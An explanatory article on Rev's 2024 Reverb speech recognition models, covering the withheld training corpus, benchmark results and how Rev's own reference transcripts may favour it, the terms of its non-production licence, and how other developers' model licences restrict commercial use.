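# Open AI models built on private training data: licences, non-commercial terms and data provenance

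## What did the transcription company Rev release in 2024, and what did it keep?

In October 2024, the American transcription company Rev released Reverb, a set of models for automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text, and diarization, which works out which speaker said which words. Anyone could download the models, and Rev called them open source, though not everyone would use that term for a release that bars commercial use. Rev kept private the 200,000 hours of recordings and transcripts used to train the speech recognition model.

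A corpus is a collection of recordings paired with transcripts. Training gradually adjusts the millions of numbers inside a model, called weights or parameters, until the text it produces comes close to the transcripts. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can then run the model without the corpus, so a company can publish the weights and withhold the corpus. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, even if the developer publishes nothing else. A licence sets out what the rights holder lets other people do, and code, weights and data can each have a different licence.

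The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER), the number of words the machine substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If a speaker says "we expect revenue to grow by ten percent next year" and the machine writes "we expect revenue to go by ten percent year", it has substituted one word and dropped another. That is two errors in ten words, a WER of 20%. A lower WER is better. Someone has to produce the reference transcript, and who produced it matters a good deal for Reverb.

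### A corpus as a by-product

Rev sells transcription. Customers send in recordings, and freelancers type them up. Rev has more than 70,000 freelance transcribers, captioners and subtitlers, according to its *Build With The Best Speech-To-Text APIs Around*. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) reports that each transcriber gets only a section of a longer file, a senior transcriber can then check and improve the transcript, and everyone works from the same style guide.

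When a customer pays Rev for a transcript, Rev is left with a recording and a corrected text of it, which a speech recognition model needs for training. The company has used such pairs for years. Rev's *Automatic Speech Recognition* describes tuning the company's models on millions of minutes of audio, with transcripts and timing data, gathered since its founding. Developers without a transcription business have to pay for transcription or find audio that already has transcripts. For *GigaSpeech*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2021) collected about 40,000 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos that came with transcripts, and after filtering kept 10,000 hours as high-quality training data.

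Rev quickly increased the amount of its own audio it used for training. *Earnings-21* (Del Rio, Delworth and colleagues, 2021) reported on two in-house models, one trained on 10,000 hours of proprietary audio and the other on 30,000. Reverb used 200,000. That is probably a small part of what the company holds. In *The World's Most Accurate Speech-To-Text API*, Rev AI advertises a library of over 7 million hours of human-verified speech, from which Rev selects its training data. Reverb's corpus would be about 3% of that, though the library may include languages other than English.

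### How Rev made the models

*Reverb* (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied the release, briefly describes the corpus as long recordings with several speakers, from a wide range of subjects, accents and recording conditions. It does not break the corpus down by source or year, or discuss what the speakers had agreed to. It reports that 120,000 hours have verbatim transcripts, with false starts, filler words and laughter left in. The other 80,000 hours have non-verbatim transcripts, which the transcribers lightly edited to make them easier to read.

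The model learns from short clips paired with the words spoken in them, so Rev had to match its transcripts to the audio before training. It did this with a joint process of normalization and forced alignment. Normalization converts written forms into spoken ones, so that "$5" becomes "five dollars", and forced alignment finds where each word occurs in the audio. Rev discarded material where the text and audio matched poorly and cut the rest into short segments. It included segments where the speaker changes, so that the model would learn to handle such changes. The 200,000 hours are what remained after this filtering, and Bhandari and colleagues do not say how much audio Rev started with.

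The model has a fairly standard design. An encoder of 18 layers converts the audio into a sequence of numerical descriptions, which the system can use to generate candidate wordings. A decoder of six layers, three working forwards through the sentence and three backwards, then helps to choose among them. In its announcement, Rev (2024) gave the model's size as about 600 million parameters, significantly fewer than OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary-1B, the two models Rev compared it with.

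A more unusual feature of Rev's model is a setting, from zero to one, that controls how verbatim or edited the transcript is. Rev built it with a mechanism that other researchers had developed, which adds extra weights to a multilingual model to select the output language. On one test clip, the verbatim setting produces "it's it's a it's a long list", and the non-verbatim setting produces "it's a long list". The model could learn both styles only because Rev's transcribers had used both in the corpus.

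For diarization, Rev fine-tuned (trained further) existing models from the open library pyannote.audio on 26,000 hours of its own data. Only part of Rev's main corpus had the exact speaker-change timings and careful treatment of overlapping speech that diarization needs. The smaller of the two resulting models has about 2.2 million parameters, and its fine-tuning took four days on a single graphics processor. Many university groups could run that much computation, but 26,000 hours of labelled conversation are far harder to obtain.

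### What is public, and on what terms

Rev released material in several places and under several sets of terms, and the publicity uses the word "open" for all of it. Rev did not release the audio or the transcripts in the corpus.

Rev's main GitHub repository holds code under Apache 2.0, an open source licence that permits commercial use. The README says this licence applies "only to the code not the models". Rev publishes the weights on Hugging Face. The speech recognition weights are under its own Rev Model Non-Production License, which limits them to testing, research, evaluation and personal use. To download the diarization weights, a user must share contact information with Rev and accept its conditions. A company could therefore build a commercial product on Rev's code if it used another model's weights.

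Rev also published its training code, with gaps. For diarization, it provides the script it used to fine-tune the original pyannote model and an example of the file in which users list their own recordings. The training code for speech recognition is less well documented. When a user asked on Hugging Face how to adapt the model to his own voice and vocabulary (crossdelenna, *How to finetune this model?*), someone from Rev's side pointed him to a training script in the repository, conceded that the documentation "isn't great" and promised easier tools.

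Rev's production pipeline is the complete system it built for developers. It adds more elaborate decoding, overlapping chunks of audio and formatted output. The code for running it on one's own machines is in a separate public repository. In its launch post, *Redefining What's Possible in Open-Source ASR and Diarization* (Harris, 2024), Rev offered this self-hosted version at 20 cents an hour, or 10 cents for Reverb Turbo, a compressed variant that runs faster. It also offered the models free for research, evaluation and personal use.

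| Component | Public? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | No | Rev keeps them |
| Transcripts | No | Rev keeps them |
| Data-processing code | The paper outlines the method; the README lists no code for it | None |
| Training code | Yes, for both kinds of model | Apache 2.0 |
| Inference code (to run the research models) | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Production pipeline | Code for self-hosting is public | 20 or 10 cents an hour at launch |
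| Evaluation code | Yes | Apache 2.0 for the main repository |
| Weights | Yes, on Hugging Face | Rev's non-commercial licence |
| Paper | Yes | Free to read |

Rev has shared test data more freely. Its staff had already published two sets of earnings calls, with audio and transcripts. The first, Earnings-21, has 39 hours. *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022) describes the second, which has 119 hours from companies in 27 countries. VoxKitchen's *Earnings-22* page lists the second set under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse if the user passes on the same terms.

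People outside Rev can run Reverb, test it and train it further on their own recordings. They cannot rebuild it from the original training data, or check whether that data included recordings from the test sets or very similar ones, which would inflate its scores.

### The benchmark results

Rev compared its models with Whisper and Canary on long recordings from the two sets of earnings calls and Rev16, a set of 16 podcast episodes, and on short clips from GigaSpeech. The figures below are WER in percent, and those for Rev16 use the verbatim reference.

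| Model | Earnings21 | Earnings22 | Rev16 | GigaSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverb, production pipeline | 7.64 | 11.38 | 7.99 | not reported |
| Reverb Turbo, production pipeline | 7.88 | 11.60 | 8.25 | not reported |
| Reverb, research model | 9.68 | 13.68 | 10.30 | 11.05 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 13.67 | 18.53 | 10.67 | 10.02 |
| Canary-1B | 14.40 | 19.01 | 13.82 | 10.12 |

In the headline comparison, Reverb's error rate on Earnings21 is 7.64%, against 13.67% for Whisper, or 44% fewer errors. On Earnings22, where most speakers are not native speakers of English, the rates are 11.38% and 18.53%. Both of Reverb's figures come from the production pipeline, whereas Rev ran Whisper and Canary in a plain set-up that cuts the audio into 30-second chunks with no overlap. The research model is the fairer match because Rev ran it in much the same way. It still beats Whisper by four to five points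 on the earnings calls, but that lead is about a third smaller than the production pipeline's. On the podcasts, it leads by less than half a point.

The order changes on GigaSpeech. Of its own models, Rev tested only the research model there, and it came last of the three compared, with 11.05 against 10.02 for Whisper.

The diarization results are more modest. Rev measured them by word diarization error rate, roughly the share of words credited to the wrong speaker. On Earnings21, the original pyannote model scored 5.1%, and Rev's two versions scored 4.7% and 4.6%. On Rev16, the error rate fell from 9.0% to 7.7% and 7.8%. Rev advertises a relative improvement of 22.25% for the larger version across five test suites, but the two suites with published scores show gains of about 10% and 13%. The improvement must have been much larger on at least one of the other three, which Rev does not name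 in its model card.

All of this describes the autumn of 2024, when Rev could call Reverb the most accurate English system in the world. The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks* reported in March 2026 that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, claimed first place on a public leaderboard with an average WER of 5.42%. Rev is also no longer the only company to offer adjustable transcription style. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) lists configurable transcription styles and diarization among the model's new features.

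### Whose transcripts set the standard

GigaSpeech is also the only one of the four tests that Rev did not transcribe, as Bhandari and colleagues point out. Rev's researchers ordered verbatim transcripts of both sets of earnings calls from the company's own human transcription service, which also produced the reference transcripts for the podcasts.

This could favour Rev without any error or bad faith on its part. Suppose a speaker says "um, we, we expect growth". A Rev transcriber working verbatim writes down every word, and a model trained on such transcripts will tend to do the same and score perfectly. A model that writes "we expect growth" drops two of the five words and gets a WER of 40%, although many readers would prefer its version.

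Heuser and colleagues, a group of university linguists and Rev staff, measured how large such effects can be. They took ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English and obtained four human transcripts and two machine ones. When they scored the human transcripts against each other, the WER was roughly 10% to 20%. The choice of human reference could change a machine transcript's WER by about five points. The transcripts from Rev's people and Rev's model were the most alike, which the researchers attributed to the shared style guide and to training data from the same pool of transcribers. However, Rev's model did about as well against the linguists' own transcript as against those from Rev, so its accuracy did not depend on having a Rev reference. It did worse against the transcript from another firm, Amberscript, but so did Whisper.

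Rev's researchers then tried to remove the effect of transcription style from the comparison. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, had the same audio transcribed both verbatim and non-verbatim, and counted a machine's wording as correct if it matched either version. For OpenAI's system on the podcasts, WER was 11.21% against the verbatim version alone and 5.45% when either version counted, so about half of its apparent errors were differences of style.

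The researchers also scored only the words on which both human versions agreed. On a ten-hour sample of Earnings-22, Rev's verbatim system had scored 7.74 against a verbatim reference, compared with 13.11 for OpenAI's system (lower is better). On the agreed words, OpenAI's system scored 3.83, ahead of Rev's 5.86 in its verbatim setting and 4.62 in its non-verbatim one. On the podcasts, the two companies were practically level. With only one style of reference, the researchers wrote, "Rev's model would always look better if the style matched". They acknowledged that their own method probably still had a small bias towards Rev, because Rev's transcribers produced all the references.

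That study tested the two companies' paid online services, not the files Rev published in October, so its numbers do not apply directly to Reverb. They still make it hard to treat the Earnings22 result as proof that Reverb recognizes more of what people say. A good part of its lead probably comes from following Rev's conventions closely. This is useful to a video editor or court reporter who needs every hesitation on the page, but much less so to someone who wants the content of a meeting.

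Bhandari and colleagues explain the weak GigaSpeech score differently. The clips in that test last 5.7 seconds on average, while Rev designed its model for long recordings, so they conclude that the model may not suit short-form uses such as voice search. This is plausible, but the style of the references may also have contributed. Rev ran the model in verbatim mode, so any repetition that GigaSpeech's transcribers had left out could count as an error. A test on long recordings with another firm's transcripts would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

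## What does Rev's licence allow and forbid?

Anyone could run such a test on Rev's published weights after accepting the Rev Model Non-Production License. Users must give Rev their contact details before downloading either the speech recognition or the diarization weights. The licence gives them fairly broad rights to copy and modify the model but much narrower rights to use it, and its limits apply to the transcripts as well as the software. Rev described the licence as non-commercial when it launched Reverb, but parts of the text are stricter than that and others are unclear.

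### Copying, modifying and sharing

Clause 2.1 lets anyone in the world use, copy, modify and distribute the model, and generate transcripts with it, for free. Users cannot transfer these rights or grant them to someone else. If a user shares a copy, the recipient gets a licence directly from Rev under clause 2.2. The user must include the licence text and a short attribution notice with the copy.

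Under clause 1.1, the terms apply to every copy of the model, wherever the user got it. Other people also republish Rev's weights. On Hugging Face, for example, csukuangfj posted a converted version of the first diarization model, with a licence file and a note that the terms are non-commercial. Someone who finds that copy may never see Rev's download page, so it is unclear whether they have agreed to the terms.

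The rules for derivatives, such as a fine-tuned version of Reverb, are harder to follow. Clause 2.3 lets users distribute derivatives under "additional or different terms", but also requires them to hold recipients to the same terms. Users can probably add a harmless condition, such as a request for citation, but they cannot loosen Rev's limits, which clause 4.3 applies to every derivative. A university that fine-tuned Reverb on medical speech therefore could not release the result under Apache 2.0, however much of its own data it had added. It would not have to publish the new model or give it to Rev, though, and the licence gives Rev no rights to the university's recordings.

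### The limit on use

Clause 3.2 contains the most important restriction. Its first part allows use only "for testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments". Its second part forbids users to supply the model, a derivative or a transcript as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This ban covers online services that run the model in the background.

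Rev defines "Personal" use as non-profit and non-commercial, with no direct or indirect connection to commerce, business operations or a job. The term "Non-Production Environment" comes from software development, where "production" means the live system that people rely on. Rev's definition excludes "live, real-world conditions", commercial operations, revenue-generating activities, and direct interactions with or effects on end users. Settings that may qualify include research, development, testing, quality assurance, training, internal evaluation and demonstrations.

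The two definitions are hard to reconcile. A woman who records her grandmother's stories and transcribes them with Reverb for the family is plainly making personal use of it. But the recording is real and she wants to keep the transcript, so it is hard to see how she avoids "live, real-world conditions". If personal use must also take place in a non-production environment, she can do little more than try the model out. Yet Harris, announcing the licence for Rev, promised personal use "at no cost".

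She could argue that "in Non-Production Environments" applies only to "evaluation purposes", the item just before it. This is a little strained, because "purposes" belongs to all four items on the list. A better argument is that the strict reading makes "Personal" almost redundant, since the list already includes testing and evaluation. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every term some effect, and they often resolve real ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract. Rev's public promise would also help her. She is probably safe, but someone who carefully read only the licence could easily conclude that she isn't.

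Companies that want to try Reverb before paying for it face a similar problem. Internal evaluation can count as non-production use, but Rev excludes internal use by employees in the context of their employer's commercial business. Employees who evaluate software for a company are nearly always acting in that context, so a literal reading would rule out most of the evaluation that Rev advertised. Rev more likely meant that staff may measure the model's accuracy but not rely on its transcripts in their ordinary work.

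### The limit on transcripts

Rev claims no ownership of what the model produces, but clause 4.2 makes the use of transcripts subject to the limits in clause 3.2. A student who transcribed interviews for a thesis and later wanted to include the transcripts in a book she was selling would need Rev's permission, or she could transcribe the recordings again with a different tool.

If a user breaks the terms, Rev may end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete every copy. The usage limits survive termination under clause 7.2, so they would still apply to transcripts the user had already made.

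The drafting is also incomplete. Clause 3.2 covers transcripts, but the definitions of "Personal" and "Non-Production Environment" refer only to using the model or a derivative. What it means to use a text file in a test system is much less clear than what it means to run a model on one. The licence also does not require users to attach its terms when they share a transcript on its own, and a person who receives one by email has made no agreement with Rev. The duty to pass on the terms for outputs appears only among the conditions for distributing a derivative.

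### Who carries the legal risk

Rev provides the model "as is" and, in section 6, disclaims any warranty of title or non-infringement. This means it does not promise that it holds all the necessary rights or that the model does not infringe other people's. Free software usually comes with a disclaimer like this, but it matters more here because users cannot inspect the corpus to judge the risk.

Clause 5.2 requires users to indemnify Rev (cover its losses) for claims connected with their use or distribution of the model, derivatives or transcripts. The clause has no financial cap and no exception for problems that began with Rev's training data. If a laboratory publishes a fine-tuned version of Reverb and a speaker whose voice is in the training data sues Rev over that release, Rev could cite the clause's broad wording and ask the laboratory to pay. The laboratory would answer that Rev chose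 the recordings. Clause 5.1 excludes nearly all of Rev's liability to the user.

Under clause 7.3, users lose their licence on the day they sue Rev "or any other entity" claiming that the model or a derivative infringes their rights. A similar clause in Apache 2.0 ends only the patent licence, and only when the user sues over patents. Rev's clause covers intellectual property and "other rights", which might include privacy or a person's control over their own voice.

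A podcaster who suspected that her recordings were in the corpus could still sue. She would have no licence to lose if she had never used Reverb, but if she had been running the model to look for traces of her recordings, she would have to stop and delete it unless a court gave her access. That could deprive her of useful evidence for her case.

### Wording adapted from Mistral

Some of the awkwardness probably comes from the licence's origins. In May 2024, about four months before Rev released Reverb, the French company Mistral AI introduced its own Non-Production License for Codestral, a language model that writes code. Mistral AI (2024) explained that other companies were building high-margin products on its models, sometimes without contributing to Mistral's success. It wanted businesses that depended on its work to pay, but planned to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0.

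In *Codestral*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2024) quoted clause 3.2 of Mistral's licence and called the licence "extremely restrictive". The clause's wording is almost identical to Rev's, apart from the company's name and the references to outputs. The clause requiring everyone else to get a separate licence from the company also matches closely. Rev's definition of its model includes "instructed checkpoints", a term for language models trained to follow instructions, although Reverb has none. That term also appears in Mistral AI's Research License, a later text with very similar numbering and definitions.

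The distinction between production and non-production use suits a code model reasonably well, because developers routinely keep experimental code separate from the live product. Transcription often has no such division, because a person who wants to know what was said in a recorded interview has what they need as soon as they get a usable transcript.

Rev added outputs to both parts of clause 3.2, where Mistral's version mentioned only models and derivatives. This may have changed little in practice, since ETCentric reported that Mistral's licence also prohibited commercial use of Codestral's outputs. Users were unsure about the point. On Hugging Face, nib12345 asked in *Can I use the model's output code to develop software* whether a company developer could use code from the model in a commercial website. The thread includes the advice "Stay away from these models", along with quotations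 from the restrictions.

Rev's licence also adds the word "commercial" to Mistral's wording on internal use by employees. Mistral's licence, as quoted by BigDATAwire (2024), bans such use in the context of "the company's business activities", while Rev's exception refers to the employer's "commercial business activities". This could help a charity or public body whose work is not commercial.

Rev's terms are also stricter than Mistral's Research License in several respects. Rev's indemnity covers transcripts, while Mistral's covers only models and derivatives. Unlike Rev, Mistral does not list its usage limits among the provisions that survive termination, and it does not require people who share their own derivatives to impose identical terms. But Mistral is stricter with companies, because its licence rules out even a test or proof of concept meant to generate revenue. French law governs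 Mistral's licence, and Texas law governs Rev's.

Willison gave Mistral credit for consistently calling Codestral "open-weights", whereas Rev called Reverb open source. Mistral retired the original version of Codestral in June 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Codestral* (2024). Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) instead sets a limit based on a company's revenue. Rev does not appear to have changed its licence since Reverb's launch.

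### Six users

Rev's licence clearly allows a university researcher to run Reverb on a test set and publish its word error rate, because research and testing are permitted purposes and the work affects no end users. The licence is less clear about what a researcher at a rival company may do. Publishing a comparison looks like research, but using the results to improve a commercial product involves the exception for employees' internal use.

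A sociologist can probably use the model to transcribe interviews, because her purpose is research and the licence's definition expressly includes research settings. The licence does not limit research to work on speech recognition, and Rev's announcement also welcomed academics. The phrase "live, real-world conditions" leaves some doubt, because she is using the model as a working tool and will rely on the transcripts. Quoting the interviews in a journal article should be fine as part of the research, even if a commercial publisher owns the journal. A paid study for a corporate client would be much harder to defend.

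**Captioning a podcast as a hobby** is a weaker case for free use than the family recording, though Rev's promise of free personal use still favours the hobbyist. Rev recommends a setting halfway between verbatim and non-verbatim for captions, so it had captioning in mind for the model, though not necessarily for the free licence. A podcast with paid advertisements or subscriptions doesn't qualify, because personal use excludes any activity intended to generate revenue. If the hobbyist earns nothing, the purpose is personal, but the captions still reach real listeners, which on the strict reading makes this a live use with an effect on end users. A hosting site that runs its own advertisements adds another doubt, since personal use must not have even an indirect connection to commerce.

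A reporter at a commercial newspaper may not use the free model to transcribe an interview for a story, because she is working for a company that will publish quotations from the transcript as part of its business. Even if the full transcript stayed private, the use would not be allowed, because the licence also restricts internal use. She could argue that a short trial on old recordings, to help the newspaper decide whether to buy a licence, is evaluation. Rev would probably welcome such a trial, but the exception for employees makes it unclear whether the licence allows it.

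A charity that wants to use Reverb to caption advice videos for the public probably needs a paid licence, even if it gives everything away. Its staff would be using the model as part of their employment, which rules out "Personal" use, and captioning is neither research nor testing. The videos would also reach real users under real conditions. The charity has a stronger case for using Reverb in a research project, or for an internal evaluation, where Rev's addition of the word "commercial" helps. It is less clear whether a volunteer could caption a video at home, because the licence does not specify whether unpaid work for an organization counts as personal.

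A start-up that fine-tunes Reverb may test the modified model, but may not sell it, offer it through a website or include it in a free product that promotes the business. Even before launch, building a prototype for customers may breach the licence, because "development" appears among the examples of non-production settings but not among the permitted purposes in clause 3.2. The start-up also cannot safely train a separate commercial model on Reverb's transcripts. The new model might not be a derivative, but the start-up would still be using restricted transcripts commercially.

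### The paid route

Under clause 3.3, anyone who wants to use the model in a way the free licence does not allow must ask Rev, which may grant or refuse permission as it chooses. This is dual licensing, in which a rights holder offers the same work on restrictive free terms and on separate paid terms. Researchers can examine the model and find new uses for it, while Rev keeps the right to charge businesses. But a start-up that builds its product around Rev's model before asking for a licence will be in a weak position to negotiate.

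At launch, Rev charged the same for self-hosting as for its hosted service: 20 cents per hour of audio, or 10 cents for Turbo. Self-hosting customers got no discount for supplying their own hardware, but they could keep recordings on their own premises. In the software's README, Bhandari and colleagues recommend the self-hosted version for larger deployments with strict security requirements and note that it works without an internet connection. Rev also offered unlimited use for a negotiated fee.

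A broadcaster with a 50,000-hour archive would have paid $10,000 for Reverb or $5,000 for Turbo, plus the cost of hardware and staff. CostBench's *All Rev AI Plans & Pricing* lists human transcription at $1.99 a minute, or $5.97 million for the same archive.

| Service | Price | Cost of 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reverb, self-hosted (2024) | 20 cents an hour | $10,000 |
| Reverb Turbo, self-hosted (2024) | 10 cents an hour | $5,000 |
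| Human transcription (2026) | $1.99 a minute | $5.97 million |

The hosted prices have not changed. CostBench's *Rev AI Pricing Calculator 2026* (2026) gives per-minute rates for November 2026 that work out at 20 and 10 cents an hour. Rev AI's *Straightforward Pricing, Whether You’re Testing Or Scaling* lists credit worth five hours of transcription for new users and volume-based prices for large customers. These figures do not show what self-hosting costs now, so a business planning a large job on its own machines would need a quote.

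Small users can easily avoid the licence's ambiguities by using the hosted service. Sixty one-hour interviews would cost the sociologist $12 to transcribe. But the service would not help her if she had promised to keep the recordings on her university's computers, which is one of the main reasons to want downloadable weights.

Rev continued to combine open source publicity with a paid product. In December 2024, *Rev Launches First Open-Source Spanglish Speech Recognition Model* (del Rio, 2024) announced a model for speakers who switch between Spanish and English. The model was already available through Rev's self-hosted product, but its Hugging Face release was still "coming soon".

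## Where do model licences draw the line at commercial use?

Rev limits both the purpose and the setting of use. Other developers limit only one of these, or let most businesses use a model for free and charge only those above a certain income or in a certain trade. In 2026, several Chinese companies set income or trade limits for their best models. These are language models, but their makers, like Rev, needed a way to publish weights and still earn money from them.

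### Purpose

The best-known licence terms limiting the purpose of use come from Creative Commons, a non-profit whose licences people use to share photographs, music and text. Its NonCommercial (NC) licences allow uses "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Whether a use qualifies depends on its purpose, not on whether the user is a company or a charity.

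People disagreed about what "noncommercial" meant long before anyone applied the term to model weights. *Defining "Noncommercial"*, a study published by Creative Commons in 2009, examined how American internet users understood it. Both creators and users of creative works mostly thought a use was commercial if it earned the user money or involved advertising. They were much less sure about other uses, including those by organizations and for charitable purposes. Creators generally rated uses as less commercial than users did, so some users were probably avoiding uses that creators would have allowed.

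German judges also disagreed about what counts as non-commercial use. A photographer sued the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio for putting his NC-licensed photograph on its website. In March 2014, a regional court in Cologne ruled that only private use counted as non-commercial. The higher regional court rejected that reading in October, but the broadcaster still lost because it had cropped the photographer's name out of the picture.

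In the American case *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), schools had paid FedEx to photocopy NC-licensed mathematics materials. The publisher argued that this was commercial use because FedEx profited from the copying. A federal appeals court disagreed, since FedEx was only doing for the schools what they could have done themselves. A university that pays a cloud company to run an NC-licensed model for its research could make a similar argument. The argument would be much harder to make for a cloud company that chose the model itself and offered it to every customer.

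The licence for M2.7, a language model the Chinese company MiniMax released in April 2026, defines commercial use in almost the same words as Creative Commons. It covers any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which is "prohibited without obtaining a separate, prior written authorization" (MiniMax, 2026). The ban has no revenue threshold, so it applies even to a student selling a two-dollar app.

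MiniMax's examples of commercial use may go further than its definition. One is offering paid products or services that "utilize, incorporate, or rely on" the model, which arguably covers an accountant who summarizes clients' documents with M2.7, even though what she sells is accountancy. The licence expressly allows personal use, including writing software, and non-commercial research by universities and non-profits. It doesn't settle whether someone who writes an app as a personal project may later sell it.

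### Setting

An NVIDIA licence (2025) limits models to "internal, scientific research and development and in a non-production environment". This is different from a ban on commercial use. A drug company could use such a model in its laboratory to look for a profitable medicine, because the licence covers non-production work on new technologies, but a charity could not put the same model on a public website, even for free. A non-commercial licence would probably allow the charity's use but not the drug company's.

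NVIDIA also forbids users from distributing the model or modified versions of it. Researchers who fine-tune it can publish their findings but not the resulting weights, so others cannot easily check their work. This is stricter than Rev's licence, which lets users share copies and derivatives under the same terms. NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs, but users may not run the model "for the purpose of generating works for sale or distribution".

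### Revenue

A revenue threshold lets small companies use a model commercially and makes larger ones pay. The American company Liquid AI sets its threshold at $10 million in annual revenue. Its *LFM License* copies most of Apache 2.0, but makes commercial use conditional on "You or Your Legal Entity not exceeding the Threshold". The legal entity includes parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, so a large group cannot qualify by setting up a small subsidiary.

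Liquid AI's definition of commercial use covers "direct or indirect commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This is broader than MiniMax's definition because it includes indirect advantage and omits the word "primarily". It would cover a supermarket chain that used the model only to summarize its managers' emails. Charities and other qualifying non-profits may use the models for research or non-commercial purposes whatever their income. Sites such as Hugging Face can offer the weights for free download even if they earn more than $10 million.

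Liquid AI says it wants to charge enterprises and projects that make significant revenue from its models, but not free projects, even those with many users. However, its threshold is based on a company's total revenue, including revenue unrelated to the models. A bakery with $11 million in sales would therefore need a paid licence to draft its newsletter with one of the models, while a company with $9 million in sales would not need one even if all of its sales came from them.

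Mistral went further with Devstral 2, a coding model it released in December 2025. The licence, quoted in Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026), withdraws every right if the "global consolidated monthly revenue of your company (or that of your employer)" exceeded $20 million in the preceding month, which is equivalent to about $240 million a year. Companies above the threshold cannot use the model even for research. Read literally, the reference to employers would also stop an engineer at a large bank from trying the model at home.

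MiniMax chose a different measure for M3, which it released about two months after M2.7. Under the new licence, a business must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and email MiniMax once to say it is using the model. It needs written authorization only "if such products and services generate more than 20 million US dollars" a year. This threshold counts only revenue from products that use M3, so a retailer with billions in sales could launch a small M3-based tool without authorization.

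This was a large concession, and Hugging Face users thanked MiniMax for listening to complaints about M2.7. One user still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous, and MiniMax had not changed it. The opening of the licence also grants rights only "for non-commercial purposes", although the conditions below it are clearly written as if small businesses may use the model. A court would probably read the text as a whole and side with the small business, but a cautious lawyer might want MiniMax to confirm that the use is allowed.

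### Type of business

Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Hosting companies load published weights onto their own machines and sell inference to customers, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They charge by the token, a short piece of text. Users depend on hosts most for very large models, because few people have the hardware to run them.

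Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of these. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Its predecessor, K2, was released in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a very short open source licence, with an added clause requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked for opinions on the clause on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, since some people were already calling it incompatible with the definition of open source.

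Moonshot kept the display rule for K3 in July 2026 and added a more significant condition. A company that "operates a Model as a Service business" must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose" if the "aggregate revenue of the Licensee and its affiliates exceeds 20 million US dollars" over any 12 consecutive months.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* defines Model as a Service as giving others access to inference or fine-tuning in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A shop's customer service assistant would not count, because the model is embedded in a specific feature. A service that only passes requests to another host would not count either. A manufacturer with billions in revenue can therefore build K3 into its products without an agreement, as long as neither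 it nor an affiliate sells model access.

For companies that do sell model access, the condition covers more than hosting K3. A company above the threshold that runs a cloud service hosting other firms' models would need Moonshot's agreement to put K3 in a spreadsheet program, while a competitor without such a service would not. The licence exempts internal use only if the company keeps the model's outputs from third parties. Sorting internal documents with K3 would qualify, but using it to write code that the company ships to customers probably would not.

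Alibaba set similar limits on Qwen3.8-Max, with a higher threshold. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, companies that offer a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" need a separate licence if their aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, confirms that this includes affiliates' revenue. Alibaba also left some features out of the downloadable version, which handles only text and lacks the million-token context window, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

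The work assistant category protects Alibaba's own products. In the licence for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qwen defines an AI work assistant as an independent product "primarily designed for AI-assisted coding or office productivity" and gives Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools and shopping assistants do not count, so a developer can build almost anything with the model except a direct competitor to those products.

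The Flash-Next licence has no revenue threshold for hosts and work assistants, so even a two-person start-up in either business needs permission before any commercial use. It would not need permission for Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0. Alibaba was more restrictive still with its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it released in November 2026 without publishing the weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

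Two other Chinese developers have kept the ordinary MIT licence, which lets anyone host the model and charge for it. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek uses it for V4-Pro and Zhipu for GLM-5.3-Flash. Unlike Moonshot, Zhipu started with stricter terms and later loosened them. Its first ChatGLM model was for non-commercial research only, and the next two required businesses to register.

### Two companies under the same licences

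Huxiu illustrates Kimi K3's condition with a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling model access, and a cloud provider with $10 billion in revenue that has just begun to offer K3. The table shows how the other licences would apply to the same two companies, assuming that each wants to sell API access to the model and that the cloud provider has not yet earned anything from it.

| Model and licence | Hosting firm, $19 million | Cloud provider, $10 billion |
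|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA research licence | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Needs written authorization | Needs written authorization |
| MiniMax M3 | Allowed with a notice and a label | Probably the same, until the product earns over $20 million a year |
| Liquid AI models | Needs a paid licence | Needs a paid licence |
| Devstral 2 | Allowed | Not allowed under the free licence |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed | Needs an agreement first |
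| Qwen3.8-Max | Allowed | Needs a separate licence first |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Needs a separate licence | Needs a separate licence |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash (MIT) | Allowed | Allowed |

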